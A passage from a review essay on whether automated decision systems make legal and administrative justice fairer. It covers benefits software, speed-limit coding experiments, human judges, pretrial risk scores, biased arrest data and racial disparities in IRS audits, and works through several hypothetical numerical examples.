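Defenders can reply that caseworkers rewrite rules too. Two hundred caseworkers may have a dozen ideas of what counts as income, and no legislature has examined those either. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, expects responsible automation to advance the values behind administrative law, and thinks algorithms may even prove more faithful agents of democratic institutions. He worries more about losing empathy, though he warns against overstating how much of it existing bureaucracies have.

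Citron's proposals are compatible with much of this. She wants systems to record how they reach each decision, hearing officers to learn about automation bias, and agencies to test their software and let the public inspect it. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) argue that agencies owe their authority to their expertise and ability to adapt. They don't want to deny agencies the technology, but they think an agency that hands both over to software undermines the case for its existence.

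Colorado's politicians took two decades to begin taking charge of the state's benefits software. The state was still using the system in December 2025 and had paid Deloitte, which maintains it, at least $315 million since 2018, according to the Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025). The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) reports that Colorado has decided to lead the development itself. A 2026 act of the Colorado General Assembly describes an opportunity to rebuild the system on published, open standards.

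### Scale

When a programmer misreads a rule, the software gets everyone's case wrong, not just the files one caseworker would have handled. TechTonic Justice says that officials and companies use AI to do harm "at scales and speeds impossible with analog methods". Critics often point to Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which governments wrongly pursued many thousands of people for money.

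But defenders of consistency point out that one correction also fixes every later decision. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims a year, and a particular rule matters in 4% of them. It has 200 caseworkers who handle 500 claims each. If ten caseworkers misread the rule, they get 200 claims wrong every year, and the agency may never notice because the errors are scattered. A program with the same misreading gets 4,000 claims wrong in a year. If the agency fixes it within 18 days, though, the program will have made only about as many mistakes as the caseworkers make every year.

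This reply holds only if the agency fixes faults quickly. In August 2024, Colorado's human services department had two years' worth of fixes and updates waiting, including 35 for food aid, according to The Colorado Sun (2024). In two years, the hypothetical fault would produce 8,000 wrong decisions. New legislation adds to the backlog, and in 2025 Congress made sweeping changes to eligibility for food aid and Medicaid. Agencies that automate may also retain fewer staff who could spot a fault. Citron reports that Florida cut the workforce of its Department of Children and Families by 43% after automating benefits.

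After correcting the code, the agency still has to find and reopen the old cases before it can repay people, some of whom will have lost their homes by then.

A single program also removes an unintended safeguard. Someone refused by a harsh caseworker could apply again and hope to get a different one. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein would call this variation between caseworkers noise, and it is unfair to people who didn't think to reapply. But it helped some people whom the first caseworker had wrongly refused. A program that wrongly refuses someone will refuse them every time, unless they can appeal to an official who is able and willing to overrule it.

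## The case that some legal decisions need a human, however accurate the machine

Some lawyers and philosophers would keep an official who can overrule a program even if the program stopped making mistakes. They argue that a correctly applied rule can still be unjust, so someone has to notice when that happens and have the authority to decide differently.

### Aristotle's correction

The argument is more than two thousand years old. In Book 5 of *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle points out that laws are general and that some cases don't fit general statements, however carefully the legislator drafts them. In such cases, he says, the judge should correct the law by supplying "what the legislator himself would have said had he been present". He compares the result to a soft lead ruler that bends to the outline of a stone.

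This requires the judge to ask what the rule was for, so it is narrower than doing whatever seems kind. The invented county set an income limit on its rent grants so that the money would go to tenants who couldn't pay. The warehouse worker whose hours were cut can't pay, so the people who set the limit would presumably have looked at her latest payslip instead of her three-month average.

A programmer could add that exception to the code, so that it uses the latest month's pay if pay has fallen by a quarter. The next applicant's pay hasn't fallen, but she has just spent a month's wages on her father's funeral. An exception for funerals would help her but not a man who spent the same amount on a new boiler. Each exception is another general rule, and programmers can only write exceptions for situations that somebody has thought of.

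So the county needs judgment somewhere, but Aristotle's argument doesn't establish that a human has to supply it. Although a coded rule can't make sense of a letter about a funeral, a language model can, and it could give a plausible account of what the county would have wanted. The argument needs a further premise to rule out leaving the judgment to such a model.

### Judging one person

Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice. He takes individual justice to mean assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them.

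Suppose a court uses records on 10,000 past defendants to score a defendant's risk. Of those past defendants, 900 match his age and charge, 60 also match his criminal record, and four also match his job and family situation. Each detail makes the comparison more specific but leaves fewer people to compare him with, and a description that fits only him leaves none. Real models get around this by using data on people who are only partly similar, but they are still generalising from other people. Geddes (2022) similarly argues in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that predictive algorithms' reliance on facts about populations is incompatible with the law's commitment to individualized justice.

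However, judges generalise too, as the American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued at length in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). A judge who expects a defendant with a steady job to return for trial is relying on how other defendants behaved. Courts also follow precedent because they want to treat like cases alike.

This makes Binns's distinction hard to defend for predictions. It works better for questions about what someone deserves, such as whether a woman who stole baby formula should be punished. The judge wants to know what she did, what she knew and what else she could have done. Learning that 70% of similar thieves had other options doesn't settle whether she had any. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions often rely too heavily on quantifiable data, which changes the nature of the decision. For example, a program can easily count a parolee's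 missed appointments, but the reasons he missed them may not be in its data.

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes a less demanding standard that doesn't always require a human. The standard is based on how far a rule takes account of the individual, how uncertain its result is, and how much harm it could do. By this standard, a city might let software refuse a $20 parking refund but not a place in a homeless shelter.

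Re and Solow-Niederman, in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, worry about how automation affects people's values. They distinguish "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment, from "codified justice", which puts standardisation first. They expect AI adjudication both to encourage a shift towards codified justice and to benefit from it. Courts adopt software because it is efficient and appears impartial. People then get used to uniform results, and a judge who makes an exception starts to look arbitrary, which strengthens the case for more software. Researchers assessing whether the software gives good results could miss this change if they had come to share the new values.

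The shift towards codified justice can happen without AI, and it can sometimes be reversed. In the 1980s, the United States introduced detailed guidelines for federal sentencing, which the Supreme Court made advisory in 2005. But the Court could return discretion to judges because judges were still sentencing people.

### Fifty-two programmers and one speed limit

A speed limit seems to leave little room for judgment, since a car is either over the limit or not. In 2013, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues published an experiment in which 52 programmers automated the enforcement of speed limits. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks to do the work.

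Each student worked alone with the same two datasets, one of a Toyota Prius's real speeds during an hour-long commute and one of realistic speed limits for the route. The researchers told one group to enforce the letter of the law and another to enforce its intent. A third group received a spoken briefing and a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. At the upper end, a typical driver could get more than 500 tickets in an hour, on a route that never had more than two police cars. The written specification reduced the differences between the programs but did not eliminate them.

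This can happen without any bugs. In a hypothetical example, a sensor records a car's speed once per second in a 30 mph zone. The driver goes 33 mph for 40 seconds, slows to 29 mph for two seconds, then goes 34 mph for a minute.

| How the program counts | Tickets |
| --- | --- |
| One for each reading above the limit | 100 |
| One for each unbroken stretch above the limit | 2 |
| One for each trip | 1 |
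| Only speeds more than 5 mph above the limit | 0 |

A traffic officer rarely has to choose between these methods, because she stops the car once and either writes a ticket or doesn't, but the students had to choose one in advance and apply it to every driver. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), when the researchers asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no, and the other said she would if she could code in an exception for herself.

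The experiment is good evidence for Citron's complaint that programmers make rules without anyone noticing, but weaker evidence that each case needs a human. The students had no legal training, and a transport ministry could settle most of their questions by publishing a 5 mph tolerance and a limit of one ticket per trip. Involving lawyers doesn't guarantee agreement, though. In *Cod(e)ifying The Law*, Escher and colleagues (2022) asked experts in law and computer science to build tools from a statute, and their preliminary results also varied considerably. But once a government has chosen one official program, every driver at least gets the same interpretation.

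Even a good specification can't cover every case. A driver who speeds because her passenger is bleeding may have a defence of necessity, but the Prius data contained nothing about passengers. She needs a way to explain this to someone or something that can act on it.

### Letting some offences go

Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that legislators wrote many laws assuming enforcement would be costly and therefore patchy. If so, enforcing every breach can change a law's effect even when its wording stays the same.

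Suppose the fine for speeding is $200 and police catch one offence in 100. Someone who speeds 100 times pays $200 on average. With a camera that catches every offence, the same person owes $20,000, which legislators probably didn't intend. Van Doren, in *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, suggests that strict laws with limited enforcement might be called "optimal hypocrisy". His example is a Maryland highway near his home with a 55 mph limit, where anyone who drove that slowly would risk being hit from behind.

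Hartzog and colleagues divide law enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action. They think an agency that automates one of these should generally preserve human slowness and unpredictability in another. Iowa City did this with an ordinance that barred automated traffic enforcement unless an officer saw the violation and issued the ticket on the spot.

Their other main example supports their argument less well. In Modesto, California, a police officer reviewed about 40 cases from the city's red-light cameras each morning and rejected around 20% of them. But the problems he described were mostly blurred photos, blocked views and cars only just over the line. He was checking the evidence more than showing mercy, so better cameras would reduce the need for his review.

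They also argue that societies need some lawbreaking to change, and cite Thoreau, Gandhi and Martin Luther King. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) raises a related concern about digital searches, such as DNA matching, that detect crime "too well". But people can still break an unjust law in front of a camera, and protesters often accept punishment to draw attention to their cause. The argument applies better to technology that makes the forbidden act impossible. According to Robohub, Hartzog also considers such technology worse than perfect enforcement.

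A simpler remedy for excessive fines is for the legislature to cut the $200 fine to $2 or raise the limit, which seems more honest than relying on officers to ignore violations. But cities may not want to lower fines that bring in money. Philadelphia's red-light cameras earned the city $17 million in 2013. Leniency can also be part of a system's design. *Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of baseball's automated system for calling balls and strikes, found a deliberate gap between a clear rule and the way the technology enforces it.

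### Who benefits from discretion

An official who can show mercy can also withhold it. Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge this and cite the law professor Elizabeth Joh, who notes that police often use traffic stops as a pretext to look for other crimes and that stereotyping makes this power dangerous. If cameras replaced those stops, policing could change drastically. A black driver whom police keep stopping might well prefer a camera, which lets nobody off, to an officer who lets other drivers off.

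Agencies can limit this kind of prejudice by automating the first decision and letting people ask a human for an exception. But then people have to ask to get leniency, and some are more likely to ask than others. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* gives the example of wealthy parents who challenge their children's low but correct grades. If the people who hear these appeals often give in, total errors can rise.

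A hypothetical program fines 1,000 people, half of them rich and half poor. In each half, 50 people deserve an exception, so the program makes 100 mistakes. An official then hears appeals. Forty of the deserving rich people appeal, but only ten of the deserving poor people do, and the official excuses all 50. Another 120 rich people appeal without a good reason, and the official excuses half of them. This leaves 110 mistakes: 50 deserving people who still have to pay and 60 undeserving people who don't. Individual justice has improved for 50 people, but there are more errors overall, and 40 of the 50 people still wrongly fined are poor. The agency could help by having someone review every fine, even without an appeal, but it would have to pay for the staff.

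Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, tests the argument more systematically. He limits the question to decisions that governments make in large numbers and for which they have enough past data to make good predictions. These include welfare, bail and sentencing decisions, but not many of the matters that courts now settle by trial. He considers four grounds for a right to a human decider:

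1. Humans may be more accurate across the population.
2. People have an interest in taking part and in the reasons for the decision.
3. The state may owe people reasoned and individual treatment.
4. Machine decisions may harm society more widely.

Huq concludes that none of these arguments justifies a general right to a human decision. He also thinks human and machine decisions differ less than they seem to, because people shape a machine's decisions too, only earlier, as in the speed-limit experiment. He would instead give people an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

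Insisting on human decisions can lead to worse results. Huq cites Flint, Michigan, which had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city went back to human decisions and found far fewer defective pipes. Because inspecting pipes involves no question of mercy, the example is evidence about accuracy but not about judging what people deserve. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* notes that Huq accepts that humans may do better at some decisions.

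His proposal also leaves Aristotle's problem unsolved. Calibration is measured across many people, so a score can be perfectly calibrated even if the rule that uses it makes no sense for the warehouse worker. Huq has a strong case against having a human make every bulk decision, but people like her still need some way to get the rule corrected.

### The argument in 2026

Judges have been publicly arguing for human judging now that AI can draft their rulings. In June 2026, Jonathan Sumption, a retired UK Supreme Court judge, wrote that AI cannot empathise with people and "their failings and their follies", according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. He thinks a judge's impressions and moral and emotional responses matter as well as logic. He also predicts that people will accept defeat less readily from a machine, which researchers can test.

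Neilson (2026) reports in *The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night* that Peter Quinlan, the Chief Justice of Western Australia, used AI to rewrite his favourite poem in the styles of Taylor Swift and Nick Cave. He concluded that the rewrites lacked raw conscious experience, and that its absence could make law "inhuman".

Volokh's blind comparison could show whether conscious experience makes for better rulings, and experiments can measure whether language models apply rules more rigidly than judges. But a blind comparison covers only part of what may be at stake. In UNSW's *AI Insider* (2026), the law professor Lyria Bennett Moses lists outputs, outcomes and processes as separate things to consider before AI decides cases, and Volokh's panel would read only the outputs.

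Replacing a judge with a machine could lose two things that a written opinion would not show. If Lind and Tyler are right that litigants want their community to take them seriously, a machine that experiences nothing may be unable to provide this, however attentive it sounds. A judge who sends someone to prison is also personally responsible for that decision and has to live with it. Both points matter more for a prison sentence than for a benefit calculation. They also count against a human judge signing an AI draft without thinking about it.

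The defence of human judges therefore assumes that judges have enough time and support to give each case real attention. Appleby (2026), who has studied since 2012 how to regulate and support judges, takes this perspective in *Returning to the Human Judge in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

Some defenders of human judges don't want an absolute ban. In a lecture published in August by the Judiciary of England and Wales (2026), the speaker said it was essential to the rule of law to resist autonomous machine judging unless the parties had given fully informed consent. This treats a human decision as a right that people can give up. Two companies with good lawyers can make that choice freely, but a tenant who could have a machine's ruling tomorrow or a judge's in a year may agree only because she can't wait that long.

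## The case that the effect depends on the institution using the machine

A fourth group of writers thinks software has no fixed effect on fairness. They think the same program can help or harm people depending on what it predicts, what officials do when it flags a case, and what it replaces.

American courts already use the same prediction in different ways. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that judges use estimates of who will miss court both to detain people and to choose them for supervised release, which lets them await trial at home under conditions. In Cook County, Illinois, supervised release means electronic monitoring, while a pilot in Queens, New York, offered counsellors and social services. So one defendant could spend the months before trial wearing an ankle monitor while another with the same score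 sees a counsellor, and an audit of the score would not detect this difference.

Liu and colleagues also ask what an agency would do without the software, which the researchers Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang call the "bureaucratic counterfactual". For bail, the judge would decide using discretion. In the invented county with the rent grants, the phone form replaced an interview for the 1,000 qualifying tenants who used to apply. The other 2,000 had not applied before.

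### Prediction as a mirror

*Bias In, Bias Out* (Mayson, 2019), an article about risk scores in American criminal justice, compares prediction to a mirror of the past. Predicting crime means finding traits that went with it before and assuming they will again. If police arrested black people more often than white people, an accurate prediction of arrest will rate black people as riskier on average. A judge who looks at a defendant's record predicts in the same way from less data, which Mayson describes as a cloudy reflection compared with the algorithm's precise one.

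Mayson therefore rejects three popular remedies. If removing every input that correlates with race eliminates the disparity at all, it also makes the predictions less accurate. Adjusting the scores until the groups match assumes that someone knows how often each group really offends. Banning scores leaves prediction to judges, whose guesses Mayson expects to be at least as unequal and harder to check. She concedes, though, that the evidence that software is more accurate than judges isn't conclusive.

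She would first change what the tools predict. Most estimate the chance of an arrest, often for any offense, although the risk that matters is serious crime. If no data fairly represent serious crime, she thinks neither software nor a judge has a basis for predicting it. This condition is demanding and easy to miss in an article that defends algorithms against their critics.

She would then change how the state responds to a high risk score. Blame can justify punishment because it concerns a choice someone has made. Risk is only an estimate of what may happen, and a victim of circumstances can pose as much risk as a ruthless manipulator. A high score therefore gives the state a reason to reduce the chance of harm at the least cost, but no reason to make anyone suffer. Reducing that chance may mean finding the person housing or drug treatment, or getting a suspended driving licence restored.

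The mirror argument leaves out the fact that judges can be more erratic than software. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, notes that accurate sorting reproduces an existing pattern in ways that more random procedures would not. An erratic judge releases some high-risk defendants by accident. If a disproportionate number of them are black, her mistakes slightly narrow the racial gap in detention, and a more accurate score would widen it again.

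### One score, two responses

The hypothetical score from the table of errors flags 240 of 1,000 defendants, including 60 of the 100 who would miss court. Suppose one court jails everyone flagged for the 30 days before the hearing. Another court texts everyone flagged the day before the hearing with the time, the address and a number to ring if they need a lift, and this prevents one missed hearing in three.

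| | Jail | Text reminder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed hearings prevented | 60 | 20 |
| Missed hearings remaining | 40 | 80 |
| Days in jail | 7,200 | 0 |
| Effect on the 180 people wrongly flagged | 30 days in jail each | One unnecessary text each |

Both courts use the same score, with the same false positive rate. The first court prevents three times as many missed hearings, but people who would have attended their hearings anyway serve 5,400 of the 7,200 days in jail.

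The institution's response to a flag also determines whether a gap between groups harms or helps the group flagged more often. In the second hypothetical group, where 300 of 1,000 people would miss court, the score flags 320 people, compared with 240 in the first. The second group therefore has a third more people jailed if a flag leads to jail, but gets a third more help if a flag leads to help. This is why Mayson says a higher rate of false positives can be an asset in a supportive system.

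But a text costs almost nothing, so the second court could send one to all 1,000 defendants and prevent about 33 missed hearings without using a score. Scores become useful when help is scarce, as a caseworker's time is. Even then, it may be wrong to rank people by risk. Suppose a caseworker could cut one defendant's chance of missing court from 60% to 55%. She could cut another's from 30% to 10%, because he misses court mostly by forgetting dates. If she ranked them by risk, she would help the first defendant, although she would prevent four times as many missed hearings by helping people like the second.

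Liu and colleagues describe this as a choice between targeting people by baseline risk (the chance of the outcome without help) and by treatment effect (how much help would change that chance). The treatment effect is harder to estimate because researchers need comparable people who did and didn't get help. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025), a study of a model that selects people by their risk of returning to jail, also raises the concern that those at highest risk may need more than outreach can provide. An agency might still choose to help the neediest first, but it should know how much benefit it would give up by doing so.

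Mayson expects readers to call her proposal naive, and replies that courts could still detain the few people who pose an acute threat. She also considers whether her argument would excuse crime, since crime has social causes too. She says it wouldn't, because punishment also condemns a past act, whereas managing risk is meant only to prevent harm.

In practice, the support may never arrive. Under a policing model called focused deterrence, officers are supposed to offer social help to people at high risk of violence while threatening them with heavier punishment. Mayson reports that these people tend not to receive the help. Conditional help can also become punishment if a defendant is jailed for missing a counselling appointment.

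Her main counterexample is a federal re-entry court in Pennsylvania, where she volunteered as a law clerk. It admits only people leaving prison with a medium or high risk score, and the judge asks them how the court can help. Prisons in Catalonia use a risk tool called RisCanvi, based on a model that matches the intensity of rehabilitation to risk. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) supports using such tools only to advise trained professionals, in institutions whose incentives promote "accountability and care".

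### Formal and substantive fairness

Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, wants to change how researchers judge fairness. Researchers who use what he calls formal algorithmic fairness examine one decision in isolation, checking whether people with the same risk get the same treatment and how errors are distributed across groups. Those who use substantive algorithmic fairness also consider why the groups' risks already differ and what happens to people who score badly.

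Green illustrates the difference with a perfect risk score, which would flag exactly 100 people in the first hypothetical group and 300 in the second. The score would pass the usual error-based tests because it would make no errors. But if everyone flagged were jailed, the second group would still have three times as many people jailed. Green believes that discrimination has created conditions that put black Americans at higher risk of committing crimes. On this view, a perfect score would punish black communities for those conditions while appearing fair.

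Someone who values accuracy can answer that the perfect score would also release the 180 and 140 people jailed needlessly under the ordinary score. Green accepts that some low-risk black defendants would benefit. His example is a good reason to think accuracy isn't enough, but it gives no reason to prefer a less accurate score.

His alternative has three steps:

1. Ask whether the difference between groups reflects a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, the formal tests are appropriate.
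2. Otherwise, look for reforms that reduce the difference, such as better access to education and housing, or that reduce the harm of a bad score, such as jailing fewer people.
3. Only then ask whether software can help with those reforms. Green's examples include programs that streamline the clearing of old criminal records.

The order matters because an agency that has already bought a risk score is likely to look for problems that a risk score can solve. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, sees something similar in hiring. He calls fairness work "a bandage for a bandage" when vendors advertise that their software has passed bias audits but offer little evidence that it can identify good employees.

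Narayanan thinks fairness is a property of the whole organisation that makes a decision, including its caseworkers and whoever hears appeals. He argues that even if journalists had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, people would still need to decide whether the state may jail someone for a crime he hasn't committed.

Mayson and Green disagree about what to do with risk scores in the meantime. Mayson fears that scrapping them would hide the inequality in judges' unstated reasoning. Green thinks there are options besides flawed software and flawed judges, and that risk scores make preventive detention seem more legitimate and therefore harder to replace. Narayanan concedes that it is hard to test claims like this, that small reforms prevent larger ones.

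### Could this position be wrong?

Someone who holds this view can credit a good institution when a tool helps people and blame a bad one when it hurts them, so the view fits every result and predicts nothing. Green's version is especially open to this objection because he admits that his method provides no precise roadmap, which he counts as a strength, and that its questions have no neutral answers.

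The best reply is that the position does predict which deployments will fail, if its supporters commit themselves beforehand. Failure should be more common where:

- the program predicts what officials did, such as make arrests, when the agency wants to know what people will do;
- a flag takes away liberty or money before the person can get a hearing;
- the software replaces someone who used to catch mistakes;
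- the officials who receive its advice disagree with its purpose.

Researchers could rate 50 planned deployments on these features, then wait for the results. If model accuracy predicted which deployments helped people and these features didn't, that would be strong evidence against the position.

This view also predicts that an accurate risk score can become inaccurate when the institution using it changes. Suppose a court starts texting reminders to all defendants and missed hearings fall from 30% to 20%. A score built on the old records will keep predicting 30%. John Logan Koepke and David Robinson call these "zombie predictions".

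Such tests are difficult because governments often introduce software together with other reforms. Liu and colleagues note that where jail populations fell after courts adopted risk scores, it is hard to separate the scores' effect from that of wider changes in prosecution. Explaining results afterwards is much easier than predicting them, so the objection keeps some force until more people try to predict them.

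### Six questions that divide the four positions

Few authors have answered all six questions below, so some of the predictions are inferences from a position rather than claims that any one author has made.

| Question | Software makes justice fairer | Software deepens injustice | Some decisions need a human | It depends on the institution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can engineers repair biased data? | Largely, once an audit finds the bias | Only in part, and few agencies will have to do it | Perhaps, but a repaired score still judges people by what others did | Repair achieves little if the response to a flag stays the same |
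| Are machines fairer than the humans they replace? | Usually, because they are consistent and easier to check | Often not, because they repeat old bias on a larger scale | Perhaps on average, but not in unusual cases | It varies with what they predict and whom they replace |
| Do officials use advice well? | They would do better to override it less | They defer to it even when it is wrong | Only if they have the time and authority to disagree | They follow it where it suits their aims and ignore it elsewhere |
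| Who gains when rules apply automatically? | People who were eligible but never applied | Agencies, while poor people bear the errors | People with ordinary cases, at the expense of those with odd ones | Claimants, if the agency automates help; few of them, if it automates penalties |
| Can people contest the result? | More easily than a judge's hunch, given access to the records | Rarely, without records or an expert | Only if someone can make an exception | Where the agency pays for prompt appeals |
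| Does cheap legal help bring remedies? | Often, because cost keeps people out | Less often, because the poor get inferior help | Only if someone with authority listens to the case | Only if courts and regulators adapt |

People who doubt that software is neutral also disagree on the first question. Mayson thinks that adjusting a score makes it a less accurate reflection of the underlying data. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue from the COMPAS data that common models amplify the bias in their data, and that a fairness constraint can correct for predicting the wrong thing. They also dispute the premise, which Green accepts, that black Americans commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, on the grounds that reliable data exist only on arrests.

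Curl and colleagues' argument fits best in the right-hand column on the last question. It implies that AI should help more with a form nobody opposes than with an eviction case against a landlord's lawyer. Researchers could test this prediction with court records.

Evidence about accuracy can't refute the third position, but its supporters rely on officials to notice when a rule fits badly and to act on it. UK policy also treats human oversight as the main safeguard, but Sargeant found no UK evaluation of whether that oversight works.

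## How bias enters legal data, and why measures of fairness conflict

Whether engineers can repair a biased risk score depends on how the bias got in. Engineers train risk-scoring programs on records that police, courts and tax offices made for their own purposes. Those records can produce biased scores even if every entry is true.

### Arrests in place of crimes

A court wants to know who will commit another crime, but nobody has a list of all crimes. Designers of prediction tools use arrests instead, because police record them.

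Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, and 200 people in each group commit an offence this year. Police patrol the first group's neighbourhood more heavily, so they record half of its offenders but only a quarter of the second group's. The records show 100 offenders in the first group and 50 in the second. A model that fits these records perfectly gives people in the first group a 10% risk and those in the second a 5% risk, although both groups offend equally often. The model will pass if the court checks it against next year's arrests, because police will still be patrolling the first neighbourhood more heavily.

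Detecting this kind of bias requires evidence from outside police records, such as surveys. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite national survey data in which black Americans make up about 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of people arrested for drug offences. They argue that arrests for violence are biased too, and part of their evidence is that black people make up a smaller share of convictions than of arrests. That evidence is weaker, since cases also fail for reasons other than a biased arrest, such as a witness refusing to testify.

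Even small errors in arrest records can matter. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells, 2023) cites an earlier finding that mislabelling 4% to 7% of cases can be enough to produce a statistically significant bias against black defendants in COMPAS.

Giving the model more information can make the problem worse. Michael Zanger-Tishler, Julian Nyarko and Sharad Goel showed this in 2024, using neighbourhood as an example. If two men each have three past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area and the other in a quiet suburb, the first has probably committed fewer offences, because police in his area catch a larger share of them. He is therefore less likely to offend again but may be more likely to be rearrested. Adding neighbourhood to the model improves its predictions of arrest but worsens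 its predictions of crime.

### Feedback from policing

Predictions can also change the records that later predictions rely on. In the invented case, suppose the police see the scores and move some patrols from the second neighbourhood to the first. They now record 60% of offenders in the first group and 15% in the second, or 120 and 30 people. The first group looks four times as risky as the second, even though nobody's behaviour has changed.

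Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this process in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016) by running the published algorithm behind PredPol, a program used to direct police patrols, on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. Survey data suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the algorithm would have sent officers mostly to poorer and non-white neighbourhoods, and exposed black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents. Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the program sent them. With each round, the program assigned a higher probability of crime to the places it had already chosen.

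This feedback should be weaker for crimes that victims report, such as burglary, because police receive those reports no matter where officers patrol. Drug possession has no victim to report it, so records of it depend almost entirely on where police look.

Some police records are the product of unlawful or biased policing. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019), Rashida Richardson, Jason Schultz and Kate Crawford examined 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing while under investigation or court supervision for such practices. They concluded that Chicago had fed data from these practices directly into its system. Chicago's police also kept a Strategic Subject List, which was meant to predict who would shoot someone or be shot. Officers allegedly used it as an informal list of suspects. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai recount that the list predicted who would be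 arrested, not who would be involved in gun violence.

### Missing outcomes and rare groups

A court can find out whether a defendant will return for trial only by releasing him, which creates what is called the selective labels problem. The missing outcomes can bias the data because judges don't choose whom to jail at random. They jail people who look dangerous, sometimes for reasons that are never recorded in the data.

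Suppose, for example, that 100 defendants have identical records. The judge learns that 40 of them have threatened a witness, and she jails those 40. Of the 60 she releases, six commit an offence, so a model trained on these outcomes would estimate a 10% risk for people with this record. If half of the 40 would also have offended had they been released, the true risk for the whole group is 26%. A court that relied on the model and ignored the threats would release people whom the judge had good reason to jail.

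Hochstedler Webb and colleagues tried to estimate the missing outcomes in 1,990 cases from a county in Virginia, treating both the risk score and the judge's decision as imperfect signals of what each defendant would have done. They estimated that, among defendants who posed no real risk, judges had detained 39.7% of those who were white and 51.4% of those who were black. But their data contained no record of what any defendant did after the first arrest, so the estimates depend heavily on the statistical model. The raw figures are more reliable. The score recommended detaining 19% of black defendants and 7% of white defendants, while the courts detained 59% of black defendants and 45% of white defendants.

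Risk is also harder to estimate for small groups. If a county has records on 40 Indigenous women and eight of them reoffended, the rate is 20%, but the true risk could plausibly be between about 10% and 35%. With 4,000 records and the same rate, the range would be about 19% to 21%. The model may be badly wrong about the smaller group, and an auditor would have too few cases to notice.

The UK Home Office had this problem with a tool that uses GPT-4 to summarise asylum interviews. According to Sargeant, the Home Office's tools for asylum caseworkers reportedly produced inaccurate outputs in about 9% of cases, but the pilot was too small to test whether the errors affected some groups more than others. Sargeant adds that many people with legal problems never seek advice or go to court, so they leave no legal data. Such uneven coverage may also make AI tools that sort requests for legal aid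 less accurate for some groups than for others.

### What the tax office told its software to find

A program with good data can also produce a racial gap because of what officials ask it to find. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and moderate-income workers. Selection for these audits is largely automated and doesn't use race, which the IRS doesn't record.

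In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) used names and neighbourhoods to estimate the race of taxpayers on about 148 million returns for the 2014 tax year. They found that the IRS audited black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Audits of people claiming the earned income tax credit accounted for 78% of the disparity, according to an academic study cited by GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress.

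One possible explanation is that black claimants underreport more tax. The IRS normally can't check this because it knows the correct tax only for people it has audited, which is the selective labels problem again. But it also audits some taxpayers at random for research. Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 of these random audits to simulate what would happen if the IRS used other methods to choose the same number of credit claimants for audit.

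| How the IRS chooses whom to audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaim of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest true overclaim of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted total of underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true total of underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The IRS's main program for these audits looks for overclaimed credits. If it looked for all underreported tax instead, the racial gap would reverse. The people who underreport most are often business owners who hide so much income that they appear poor enough to qualify for the credit, and they are disproportionately not black. Most of what they owe is tax on the hidden income, so a search for overclaimed credits tends to miss them.

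A search for credit errors mostly finds people who claimed a child they weren't entitled to. Black claimants make this mistake more often (27% against 16%). Elzayn and colleagues suggest that the law contributes to this, because someone who lives with an unmarried partner generally can't claim the partner's child, even if they help support the child, and black Americans are less likely to be married.

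The IRS has a practical reason for its choice. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants, who usually just get a letter asking for documents. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that the extra tax found by the more expensive audits would far exceed their extra cost, but the IRS would probably have to do fewer audits in the short term because it has a limited number of trained examiners.

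The target explains only part of the gap. If the IRS could identify credit overclaims perfectly, the two audit rates would differ by 1.08 percentage points, but they actually differ by 1.96. Prediction errors may explain some of the rest. For example, the IRS uses birth certificates to check who may claim a child, and the certificates of children claimed by black taxpayers are more likely to lack the father's name.

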